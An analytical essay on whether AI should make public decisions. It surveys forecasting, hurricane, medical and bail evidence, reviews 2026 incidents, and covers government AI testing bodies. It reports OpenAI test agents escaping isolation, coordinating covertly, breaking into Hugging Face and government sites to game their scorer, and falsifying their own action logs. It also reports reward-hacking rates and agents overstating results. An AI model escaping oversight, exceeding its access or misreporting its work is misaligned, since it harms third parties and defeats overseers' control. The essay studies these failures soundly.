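Today's language models can take account of news that the old formulas could not, so they can be compared with experts on far more subjects. On 5 September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. The questions covered many subjects, including whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that the best bots combine language models from several companies, which gather data and debate the answer. Developers can also rerun a bot on past questions, using only the information available at the time, to see which instructions work best.

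Winning a tournament with hundreds of entrants takes luck as well as skill. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI start-ups called such wins "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. On the summer 2026 questions, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time, so the result was a statistical tie.

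The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Metaculus scores forecasters on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. A 20-point gap means that when the professionals gave the correct outcome 70 per cent, the bots gave it roughly 57 per cent. At the summer gap, the bots would give it 69.8 per cent.

But the ten best bots came from a field of 274, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. A government that chose its bots carelessly would get much worse forecasts than the headline result suggests. Ranked individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. The professionals may also have had help from AI, since Telling the Future reports that top human forecasters already use it to find information.

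A second comparison had a similar result. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that AI had probably matched the people with the best forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells those people's forecasts and so has an obvious interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market moves. It described a case where its forecasters ignored a market swing about the US central bank and were right. It also said Metaculus's professionals led "by a large margin", which was no longer true in spring or summer 2026.

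Officials usually need to compare what will happen if they pass a law with what will happen if they don't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such "if" questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters.

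Even a correct "if" forecast can mislead a legislator. Suppose an AI predicts that crime will be higher in cities that hire more police. It may be right, because cities hire police when crime is rising, but a mayor who concluded that police cause crime would be seriously mistaken. The mayor needs to know what would have happened in the same city without the extra police. Nobody can observe that, so forecasts of it are much harder to score.

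### Forecasting hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast for every storm in its area every six hours, and each forecast can soon be checked against what the storm did. The centre began using AI models in its forecasts in 2025. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecast Verification Report* that Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of that season's Atlantic storms slightly better than the centre's official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The official forecasts were better than the models at predicting when a storm would strengthen rapidly.

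The model's advantage grew in 2026. Through 6 September, it predicted storms' paths five days ahead up to 30 per cent more accurately than the official forecasts, and predicted their strength about as accurately, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Google DeepMind (2026) said the model gave one more day of warning than earlier models, an improvement that would ordinarily take about a decade.

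In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett said that official forecasts beat every individual model and that AI will not replace human forecasters. The National Hurricane Center's own figures for storm paths contradict the first claim. But human forecasters did improve on AI's predictions of storm strength when Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October 2026. DeepMind's model placed the landfall correctly while the traditional models pointed towards Louisiana, but the official forecasts of the storm's strength were 20 to 40 per cent more accurate than the model's, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026).

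KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* describes how the official forecasters shaped their predictions to follow DeepMind's closely from the start. The comparison is therefore between an AI and forecasters who can see its predictions.

The officials also want forecasts to stay steady from one update to the next. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors overall, but its early forecasts jumped back and forth, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Local 10 reports that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness, because a county can't order an evacuation and then cancel it every six hours. Accuracy scores can't determine how much accuracy to give up, because that depends on what people will do with a forecast.

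### Patients and defendants

The largest randomised trial of AI in cancer screening assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram first, then two radiologists read the high-risk ones and one radiologist read the rest. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings by radiologists.

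Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues therefore counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, which include those that screening had missed. In *The Lancet* in 2026, they reported 1.55 of these cancers per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference may be due to chance, but the result suggests that the AI procedure was at least no worse. A radiologist still read every scan, so this is evidence for AI as an assistant.

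Nori and colleagues at Microsoft compared AI with doctors in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They turned 304 difficult cases from a medical journal into exercises in which the AI or doctor asks questions and orders tests. Their best system diagnosed 85.5 per cent correctly, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20 per cent on a subset of the cases. The doctors were not allowed to consult colleagues, books or a search engine, which they would normally do for a difficult case.

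A biopsy or a published diagnosis shows who was right in these studies. Bail decisions, in which a judge chooses which defendants must wait in jail for trial, are harder to check because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date if released. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, dealt with this partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones in New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people.

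*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges saw a computed risk score in some cases and not in others. The score did not make the judges' decisions more accurate, and the researchers found that replacing the judge with the score, or with a language model, would have made them worse. The score used a simple points system, and the results from one county may not hold elsewhere. But the study shows that an algorithm that looks good on past records won't necessarily improve decisions in a working court.

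Other legal decisions can't be checked against a later outcome. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in an invented war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges tended to do the opposite. Whether that makes GPT-4o the better judge depends on whether mercy has a place in the law, which lawyers have long disagreed about.

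### Research with and without an answer key

The same contrast appears within AI safety research. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests could measure, including deception and flattery, in small language models. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

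That same month, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI could judge which research is worth doing. Models had to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. The margin of error was about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5's result was hard to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

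TASTE has no independent answer key, so Baig and colleagues used agreement among people instead. Agreement between researchers was only 53 per cent at first. It rose to 68 per cent after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. Dropping the close calls as well raised it to 77 per cent. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them, so a low score shows that AI doesn't yet share expert judgement but doesn't establish that its judgement is bad.

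AI is also weak at inventing something new. Epoch AI gave agents thousands of dollars' worth of computing and asked them to find a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. The agents' write-ups also overstated their results, which matters to anyone who would rely on an AI's account of its own decisions. The test used only one human technique, so it is weak evidence of how often AI would fail to match others.

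AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a related experiment in which agents spent up to six days on the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors reviewed and rejected both results. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after testing them on poor data. When the agents found problems while reviewing their own work, they added caveats to the text instead of changing course. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but it is harder to attribute the agents' poor use of their budget to the reviewers' preferences, since both agents stopped with more than half of it unspent.

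These weaknesses may not last. Forecasting bots went from 20 points behind the professionals to a tie in about a year, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap on TASTE too. But closing that gap would show only that AI agreed with safety researchers, who might all be wrong.

### People and AI deciding together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI helped when the person was the stronger of the two, but adding a person to a stronger AI tended to make the results worse, mostly because people can't reliably tell when to overrule it.

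Doctors benefited from GPT-4 to different degrees in two randomised trials. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. In a 2025 trial, 92 doctors decided how to treat patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

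Ordinary people may gain even less. Bean and colleagues, writing in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, which was no better than people who didn't use them. Some left out important symptoms, and others didn't recognise the right answer among the model's suggestions. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

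People do benefit from stronger models in some kinds of work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models to help them speed up a training script. Those with the newer model achieved in about 4.4 hours what the others achieved in eight. Users can easily tell good advice from bad in a pilot like this because they can see whether the script runs faster.

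Proponents of the decision premise could argue that if AI is already better at a task, keeping "a human in the loop" who can overrule it may do more harm than good. Hurricane forecasters are a partial exception, because they have years of practice and find out within days which advice was right. A legislator who overrules an AI's advice on a pension law may have to wait thirty years to find out whether the advice was right.

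### Predicting what a policy will do and choosing its aim

Nearly all the contests that AI has won required a prediction or another answer that people could check. An official who makes policy also has to choose what the policy should achieve. The invented example below separates these two tasks.

Suppose a city has 1,000 defendants awaiting trial. An AI predicts exactly how many in each risk group will miss court or commit a crime if released, but not which ones. The rate is 5 per cent among 600 low-risk defendants, 20 per cent among 300 medium-risk defendants, and 50 per cent among 100 high-risk defendants. If the city releases everyone, 30 + 60 + 50 = 140 defendants will miss court or commit a crime. If it jails the high-risk group, the total falls to 90, but half of the 100 people in jail would have done neither if released.

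To choose a policy, somebody has to say how bad a failure is compared with jailing a person. In the last two columns, each jailed person counts as 1 unit of harm and each failure as either 3 or 10.

| Policy | Jailed | Failures | Total harm if a failure counts as 3 | Total harm if a failure counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everyone | 0 | 140 | 420 | 1,400 |
| Jail the high-risk group | 100 | 90 | 370 | 1,000 |
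| Jail the high- and medium-risk groups | 400 | 30 | 490 | 700 |
| Jail everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A city that counts a failure as 3 units of harm should jail only the high-risk group, and one that counts it as 10 should jail the medium-risk group too. The AI's predictions are the same in both cities. If the people of a city would choose 3 but the AI uses 10, it will jail 400 people and cause 490 units of harm, compared with 420 if everyone were released without using AI.

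An AI might also help choose the weight by surveying residents, estimating which weight most of them would accept after hearing the arguments, and pointing out where their views conflict. But somebody has to decide whose views count, and whether a defendant's should count as much as a shopkeeper's. A proponent can reply that moral questions have right answers too, and that a superintelligence would be better at finding them. That may be true, but people who disagree about morality would also disagree about how to score a trial of moral judgment, so no trial could prove it to them.

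### Whether good decisions are enough

Some philosophers would object to government by machine even if it made good decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argued that public decisions need more than good results to be legitimate. The people affected should also be able to take part in making them and to understand the reasons. If officials rely on systems too complex for anyone to follow, citizens can do neither. Danaher saw no easy remedy, because the systems are too useful for governments to give up, and a human reviewer who can't follow the reasoning can do little except approve the result.

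His argument draws on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts. Estlund accepted that some people know more about how to govern, but denied that this gives them authority over everyone else. He wrote, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The same question would apply to a superintelligence, which would be a more extreme kind of expert.

The usual reply is that human officials are opaque and biased too. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argued that critics demand a kind of explanation from machines that no person can give, since people don't know how their own brains reach a decision. Officials are also inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same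 building granted it to 88 per cent. A machine that treated like cases alike would be fairer in at least that respect.

This reply shows that opacity alone is no reason to prefer a human decision-maker. Hurricane forecasters already rely on DeepMind's model because its record is excellent and anyone can check it, even though the meteorologist Michael Lowry says in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that "We don't know why they might get a forecast right". Reasons matter more when there is no such record, as in an asylum case, where nobody may ever learn whether the applicant was really in danger.

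The court system offers some transparency even if judges' thinking is opaque. A judge has to give reasons, a higher court can reverse the decision, and elected politicians can change the law. A government could build similar protections around a machine by publishing the machine's aims, allowing appeals and letting elected officials decide how much weight each aim gets. These protections would require binding rules, including rules for the machine's supplier.

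### Regulators can use AI too

If AI becomes better than officials at nearly every decision, those officials can use it. The National Hurricane Center, a government agency, improved its forecasts by working with DeepMind. The forecasting start-up Mantic has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. An agency could ask such a system which AI companies are likely to have accidents, or what a proposed safety test would cost. It would still need staff who can use the answers well, but better AI makes these predictions and estimates easier to produce.

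A few companies train the best models, and a company whose model decided how strictly to regulate AI would in effect be judging its own case. That is a reason to leave the decision with officials, though a proponent might answer that officials who merely pass on an AI's advice add nothing, so it would be simpler to let the AI decide. How much risk the public should bear for faster progress is also a question of aims, like how much weight to give a failure in the bail example.

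The trials directly support a law requiring similar tests before an AI system takes over important decisions. Hogsett says that the centre tested AI models thoroughly before using them for operational decisions, and every year it publishes the errors of its own forecasts alongside those of the models. These comparisons show that DeepMind's model deserves trust on a storm's path and a little less on sudden changes in its strength. A law requiring such tests would give the public the evidence on which the decision premise depends.

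## What AI systems have done when given authority

In a trial, researchers choose the task and count every result. Organisations that use AI rarely do either, and much of the public evidence about AI in use therefore comes from investigations held after something went wrong. An investigation can prove that a kind of failure is possible, and sometimes show who was held responsible. It can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody counts the days when nothing went wrong, and it seldom shows whether people would have done better.

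### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Each agent had a set exercise and was supposed to work alone on an isolated computer. Without being asked to, many of the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and some then entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

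For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Many had exercises that were impossible to complete and were looking for another way to pass. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had found their answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve their scores.

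Some agents declined to take part. Another stopped because the next step was unauthorised, then carried on when a fellow agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop its agents. In late May, one of its teams saw them exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, but the staff who dealt with it didn't know how much the agents were communicating, and the tests resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced a security breach on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. The company connected the breach to its agents the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

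OpenAI had software that monitors agents' reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. The company later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. The incident is therefore weak evidence about what customers' agents will do, but much better evidence that a leading developer can lose track of its own systems during a test.

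The 700 attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But that proportion comes from one set of tests with weakened safeguards and many impossible tasks, so it is weak evidence about other settings. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. METR had recorded dozens more, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and wants companies to log them systematically. Nobody can calculate how often such incidents happen until companies do so.

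### Agents on government websites

In the middle of 2026, OpenAI's agents also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, according to press reports summarised in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. Görgen doesn't say what the agents reached there, so it is unclear how serious the incidents were.

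In June, another agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of this in August, told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox, and left the case off a list of incidents it published days later. Another intrusion occurred on 20 September, weeks after the company had announced new safeguards.

One could argue that a single company made these mistakes in a hurry and that better monitoring would fix them. OpenAI's calculation about its monitoring software supports that. But Görgen also cites a New York Times report that employees warned managers about inadequate monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack, and that managers told them the tests had to keep to the release schedule. If the report is accurate, OpenAI could have improved its monitoring, but competition discouraged it from doing so.

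### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military plans strikes with the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. Maven combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar and other intelligence, then suggests targets and weapons. It used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by importance, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that adding language models had raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000.

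The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One was a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab. Counts of the dead vary. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children.

The error began with people, years before the war. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool not connected to the database the military uses to choose targets. Staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries.

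Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays a Bloomberg report that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, had expected Maven to catch outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg's sources were officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had also reduced the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths, and none of their members looked at the site before the attack.

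Palantir denied responsibility, saying that nothing showed its software had failed and that it wasn't its job to supply accurate data or spot flaws in the intelligence. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users can come to expect more of a system than its contract promises. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks old intelligence, and an anonymous source said the feature had already found anomalies.

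Former officials blame people for the strike in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account. No published evidence shows that an AI chose the school independently, and the false entry would have misled a human planner too. People have made terrible targeting errors without AI. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

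Still, speed makes mistakes more frequent even if the machine adds no errors of its own. Suppose one target in a thousand is wrong and nobody catches it. A force that strikes 100 targets a day will make that mistake about every ten days, and one that strikes 1,000 a day will make it about once a day. The faster force also has less time to learn from the first mistake before it makes the second.

Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the strike. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had checked. In June Trump said it might never be possible to determine fault and he didn't think the United States was to blame. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so every account of Maven's role depends on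 anonymous officials, some of whom may have wanted to shift the blame.

### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. Dratsch and colleagues measured it among 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They gave the radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, said an AI had produced the ratings, and deliberately made some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

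A commander who approves a list of targets has usually not seen the sites, and so has even less basis for questioning the machine's answer than an experienced radiologist, who has seen thousands of scans. The military's assurance that people make the final decision is therefore weak if they have only minutes to make it.

Human checks can work, though. In 2026 American forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese ship because intelligence indicated that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation when they found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays the story from CNN, which had four anonymous sources. One of them said the intelligence report "almost started a war". Staff preparing a thousand strikes for one day did not have as much time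 to check each target as these officials had to check one ship.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. A military that doesn't check can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

### Two warning systems for sepsis

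Hospitals do check whether AI systems work, because they learn which patients died. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is easy to miss early and gets more dangerous with every hour of delay. In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on TREWS, an AI system that monitored about 590,000 patients at five American hospitals and alerted staff when it detected signs of sepsis. They studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did, a relative reduction of nearly a fifth, after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

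The study wasn't randomised, and clinicians may respond faster on wards that give better care anyway. The senior researcher had also founded a company that sells the system. But TREWS still has a much better record than most AI in use. It had very little authority, since it could raise an alarm but a clinician then decided whether to treat.

A rival sepsis warning system did badly. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, had sold it to hundreds of hospitals. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021 that it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the system before they use it. Its customers had bought the system without knowing how accurate it would be on their own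 patients, and the Michigan hospital found out only because its researchers compared the alerts with what happened to the patients. The National Hurricane Center's success with DeepMind's model also relied on checking forecasts against real storms.

### How often agents cheat

Organisations seldom count their AI systems' failures, so the available failure rates come from tests. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how models behave as agents. One of its measures is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task, as OpenAI's agents tried to do. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs across 25 scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.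 Gray Swan says it controls its own findings, though its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

The figures depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a similar benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent in Gray Swan's tracker. The next best model was at 39 per cent and Grok at 78. Both tests present agents with opportunities to cheat, so neither gives the rate in ordinary office work. In both, the rate varies greatly between models, which helps buyers choose a model but makes it hard to predict how "AI" in general will behave.

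A model's individual score may also be a poor guide to how several copies of it behave together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) asked Anthropic's models to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both targets, so they had to either miss too many cases or exceed the budget. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

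In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programming agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was 1 point. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from how a team did on a different task.

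Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents given one part of the job were less likely to test the complete program and less likely to fix any danger they found. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the sepsis gap, but much less of the gap on the news task. The estimate relies on another AI's reading of the records, which could have been biased because that AI already knew how each run had ended. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with power to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

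The officials describe something similar at Minab, among people and software. They say the analyst recorded the change, Central Command staff expected Maven to catch old data, and Palantir considered catching it the government's job.

### What the owners knew

Organizations that own or use AI systems have not always known what those systems did, although the argument for ownership assumes that an owner directs the system and keeps what it produces. OpenAI owned the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but learned of the attack after Hugging Face did. Outsiders, rather than OpenAI, found that its agents had visited the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that in 2024 a senior American official boasted that AI had helped choose targets for strikes in Iraq, and that Central Command later said it "did not know" whether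 AI had been involved.

Complete records would help, but an owner also has to be able to trust them. METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they handed much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

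Owners still have powers that nobody else has. Once OpenAI knew, it stopped its agents, locked away the model that had led the attack and delayed its training. It now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would be a great improvement on July, when the first alert came eight days after the break-in, but the 30 minutes start only once there is an alert.

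Ownership also carries liability. According to Görgen, a legal advocacy group has sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law. If the courts hold developers responsible for what their agents do, an owner could have to pay for actions it didn't order or notice.

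## What governments have shown they can and cannot oversee

OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Officials in Washington or Brussels probably would not have noticed sooner. Cases like this make it plausible that governments lack the capacity to oversee frontier AI, but several tried in 2026, and their record is more mixed than that premise suggests.

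### Why officials might never keep up

A company watches a model through months of training and internal use, while officials usually see the finished product and whatever else the company chooses to show them. Governments could hire people who understand models, but those people can earn far more at the companies. Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars, enough to fund the main American testing body for a century at its current $10 million a year.

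Law is also slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Even Amodei, who wants more regulation, has compared the political system to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

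The companies might still capture an agency that overcame all this, as the Review-Journal's editors feared. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the usual outcome. A favourable rule is worth a lot to each firm and costs each customer little, so only the firms organise. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete.

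National law also has a limited reach. Anyone abroad can publish a model's weights, and anyone at home can download them.

More money would help agencies with knowledge and pay, but it could make regulatory capture worse, because a stronger agency is more valuable to control.

### What government testers have found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently as CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in the title. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models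 could do. CAISI can also test in classified settings, an advantage over the companies, because most of their staff can't see secret intelligence about weapons.

Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has more public results. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. A government team has therefore found flaws that two of the most advanced companies chose to report, which is hard to reconcile with the Review-Journal's doubt that officials even understand the models.

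But knowing how to get round a model's safeguards doesn't tell an official how thousands of agents will behave together inside a company. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world, even when they only book a flight. A tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Companies lack a standard test too, so its absence isn't a reason to think they would judge agents well if officials left them alone.

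Neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model. They depend on agreements that a company could end.

### Who decided that CAISI should be small

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A government loan brings this year's total to about $15 million. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff, and the Associated Press put CAISI's regular budget at about an eighth of the British one. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The American economy is nearly eight times larger than Britain's, so Britain spends roughly sixty times as much relative to the size of its economy.

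Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that it is hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in industry. That must be true of many candidates, but CAISI has still attracted Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. In April it also appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, but the White House removed him four days later, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent head.

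In June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. At the time, OpenAI was lobbying for CAISI to get more resources and responsibilities. CAISI had not resumed publishing by November, and two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

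A bill in the House would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year, the most that House spending rules allow. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the job needs about $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount and then withdrew it.

Much of the American weakness is therefore a choice. Someone who holds the capacity premise can reply that governments tend to make such choices, and that an agency that can lose its director in four days is a weak overseer. I think that reply has force against the present arrangement. It would have less against an agency that Congress protected by statute, as it has tried to protect the Federal Reserve, but Congress would first have to pass that statute.

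### Blocking a model in June 2026

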